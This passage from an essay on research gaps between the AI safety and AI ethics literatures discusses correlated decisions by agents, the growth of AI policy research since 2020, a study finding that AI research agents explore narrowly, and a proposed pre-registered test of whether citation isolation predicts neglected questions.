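There may still be a neglected question that spans both literatures. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, Anthropic found that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so many agents tend to repeat the same poor decision. Ethics researchers have separately studied "algorithmic monoculture", where many employers use the same hiring program and the same applicants get rejected everywhere. Combined, as Swanson combined the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's, these findings suggest that companies running separate agents could reject the same people without colluding. An ethics paper quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh already makes part of this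 connection, warning that agents with shared components could have shared failures. A search of both literatures would show whether anyone has measured the effect on applicants.

### A gap from 2020 that filled

People often report gaps in a literature but seldom check later whether those gaps remain. Juric and colleagues (2020) searched for AI safety papers published up to the end of 2019 and reported a "severe lack" of research into concrete AI policies.

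Their own data already showed a change, with no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018 and strong growth in the two years after that. They wrote that there were many papers on AI governance but complained that few made concrete suggestions. Counting papers can't establish that, and they acknowledged that they hadn't read them all.

The gap seems to have closed. In papers published up to July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used ethics labels for laws such as the EU's AI Act 169 times, documentation and standards 167 times, audits 153 times, liability and redress 72 times, and systems to report harmful incidents 16 times. They used safety labels for risk assessments and audits 150 times, and for capability thresholds and other hard limits 39 times. These totals aren't comparable with the 2020 search, which used different sources. A paper about a law may not propose anything, but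 rules for audits and incident reports are very concrete subjects for policy research.

The gap most likely closed because governments started to legislate. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a much bigger political subject. Lawmakers wanted specific proposals, and researchers had draft laws to criticise. There is no sign that the gap closed because separate communities began reading each other's work.

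The case also doesn't show that isolation caused the gap. Juric and colleagues counted policy as a branch of AI safety and didn't measure how isolated policy researchers were. Extending the growth of 2018 and 2019 would have predicted what happened next. A measure of isolation helps find neglected questions only if it does better than that kind of forecast.

### AI research agents that stay close to their sources

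Researchers increasingly use AI to suggest what to study, which could reduce neglect or worsen it. A system with access to both literatures could check thousands of chains like Swanson's. But Tang and Yang (2026) found in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* that current agents mostly stay near their starting point.

Tang and Yang used five agent designs with five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields. Each idea started from five related papers. Most of the agents could search for more papers, and all had instructions to be original. Tang and Yang then converted the ideas and human papers into embeddings and measured the distances between them, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

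| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were more alike than human papers were in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. About 90 per cent of the ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent included a new research question. Most human papers also address established questions, so it is hard to know whether 10.5 per cent is low without the same figure for human papers.

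The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human papers in that row each cite at least one of the five starting papers, but a paper may cite another only for a dataset or a statistical test. Such papers can be about almost anything, which raises the average distance for human papers. The models were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Four had 35 billion parameters or fewer, and the fifth was GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.4's ideas fell in areas as highly cited as the human papers, but they were also the most alike, so a better model may not explore more widely.

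For questions between communities, the main limitation is how Tang and Yang chose the starting papers. They defined research areas by bibliographic coupling, which groups papers with similar references, and always gave an agent five papers from the same area. An agent given three papers on correlated choices by AI agents and two on hiring programs might immediately propose a question that joins the two topics. Comparing such mixed sets with single-area sets would show whether agents can help fill the gaps between communities or only reproduce the existing boundaries faster. If agents only reproduce the boundaries, and researchers follow their suggestions, questions between communities could become more neglected even as the number of papers grows.

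### How to test the prediction

Everyone who looks for neglected questions in a network today knows roughly which topics are fashionable, and it is easy to find a gap and then think of reasons why it matters. A fair test would measure isolation first and judge neglect later:

1. At the end of 2026, divide safety and ethics papers into narrow topics according to their text, and list pairs of topics with one from each community. For each pair, compare the citation rate between the two topics with the rate between equally similar topics in the same community.
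2. Have people who know both fields write down the best joint question for each pair and rate its importance and tractability, without seeing the citation rates. Record how many papers each topic has and how fast that number is growing.
3. Publish the questions, the ratings and the planned analysis, so that nobody can pick the convenient cases afterwards.
4. At the end of 2031, show a new panel the work done on each question since 2026, again without the citation rates. The panel judges whether the question got the attention it warranted, and whether any important result could have come years earlier with the methods of 2026.
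5. Check whether isolation predicts those judgements among questions that had similar ratings, sizes and growth in 2026.

The last step separates isolation from simpler explanations of neglect. If isolated and well-connected pairs with the same growth and tractability are equally neglected, the citation network does not help predict neglect. The panel should include members of both communities and report each group's judgments separately, since they may disagree about what deserved attention.

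The test would need a large sample. If 10 per cent of well-connected pairs and 20 per cent of isolated pairs contain a neglected question, a study would need about 200 pairs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 50 of each, it would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Safety and ethics may not have 200 isolated pairs of topics with a sensible joint question, so the study might need to include other fields.

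A question that nobody has studied by 2031 is the hardest to judge, because it could be a missed opportunity or a dead end. Funders could settle some of these cases by choosing unstudied questions at random from both isolated and well-connected pairs and funding a small project on each. If raters who didn't know which kind of pair each project came from judged the results from isolated pairs to be better, that would be good evidence that isolation leaves useful work undone. The same study could test Zollman's argument by listing the rival methods in use on each topic in 2026 and counting how many are still used in the well-connected topics and the isolated ones.

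Researchers could get an answer sooner by starting from older papers, but the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* had too few safety papers in 2020 to divide into narrow topics. Papers up to the end of 2023 would probably be enough, and a panel could judge the outcomes in 2028.
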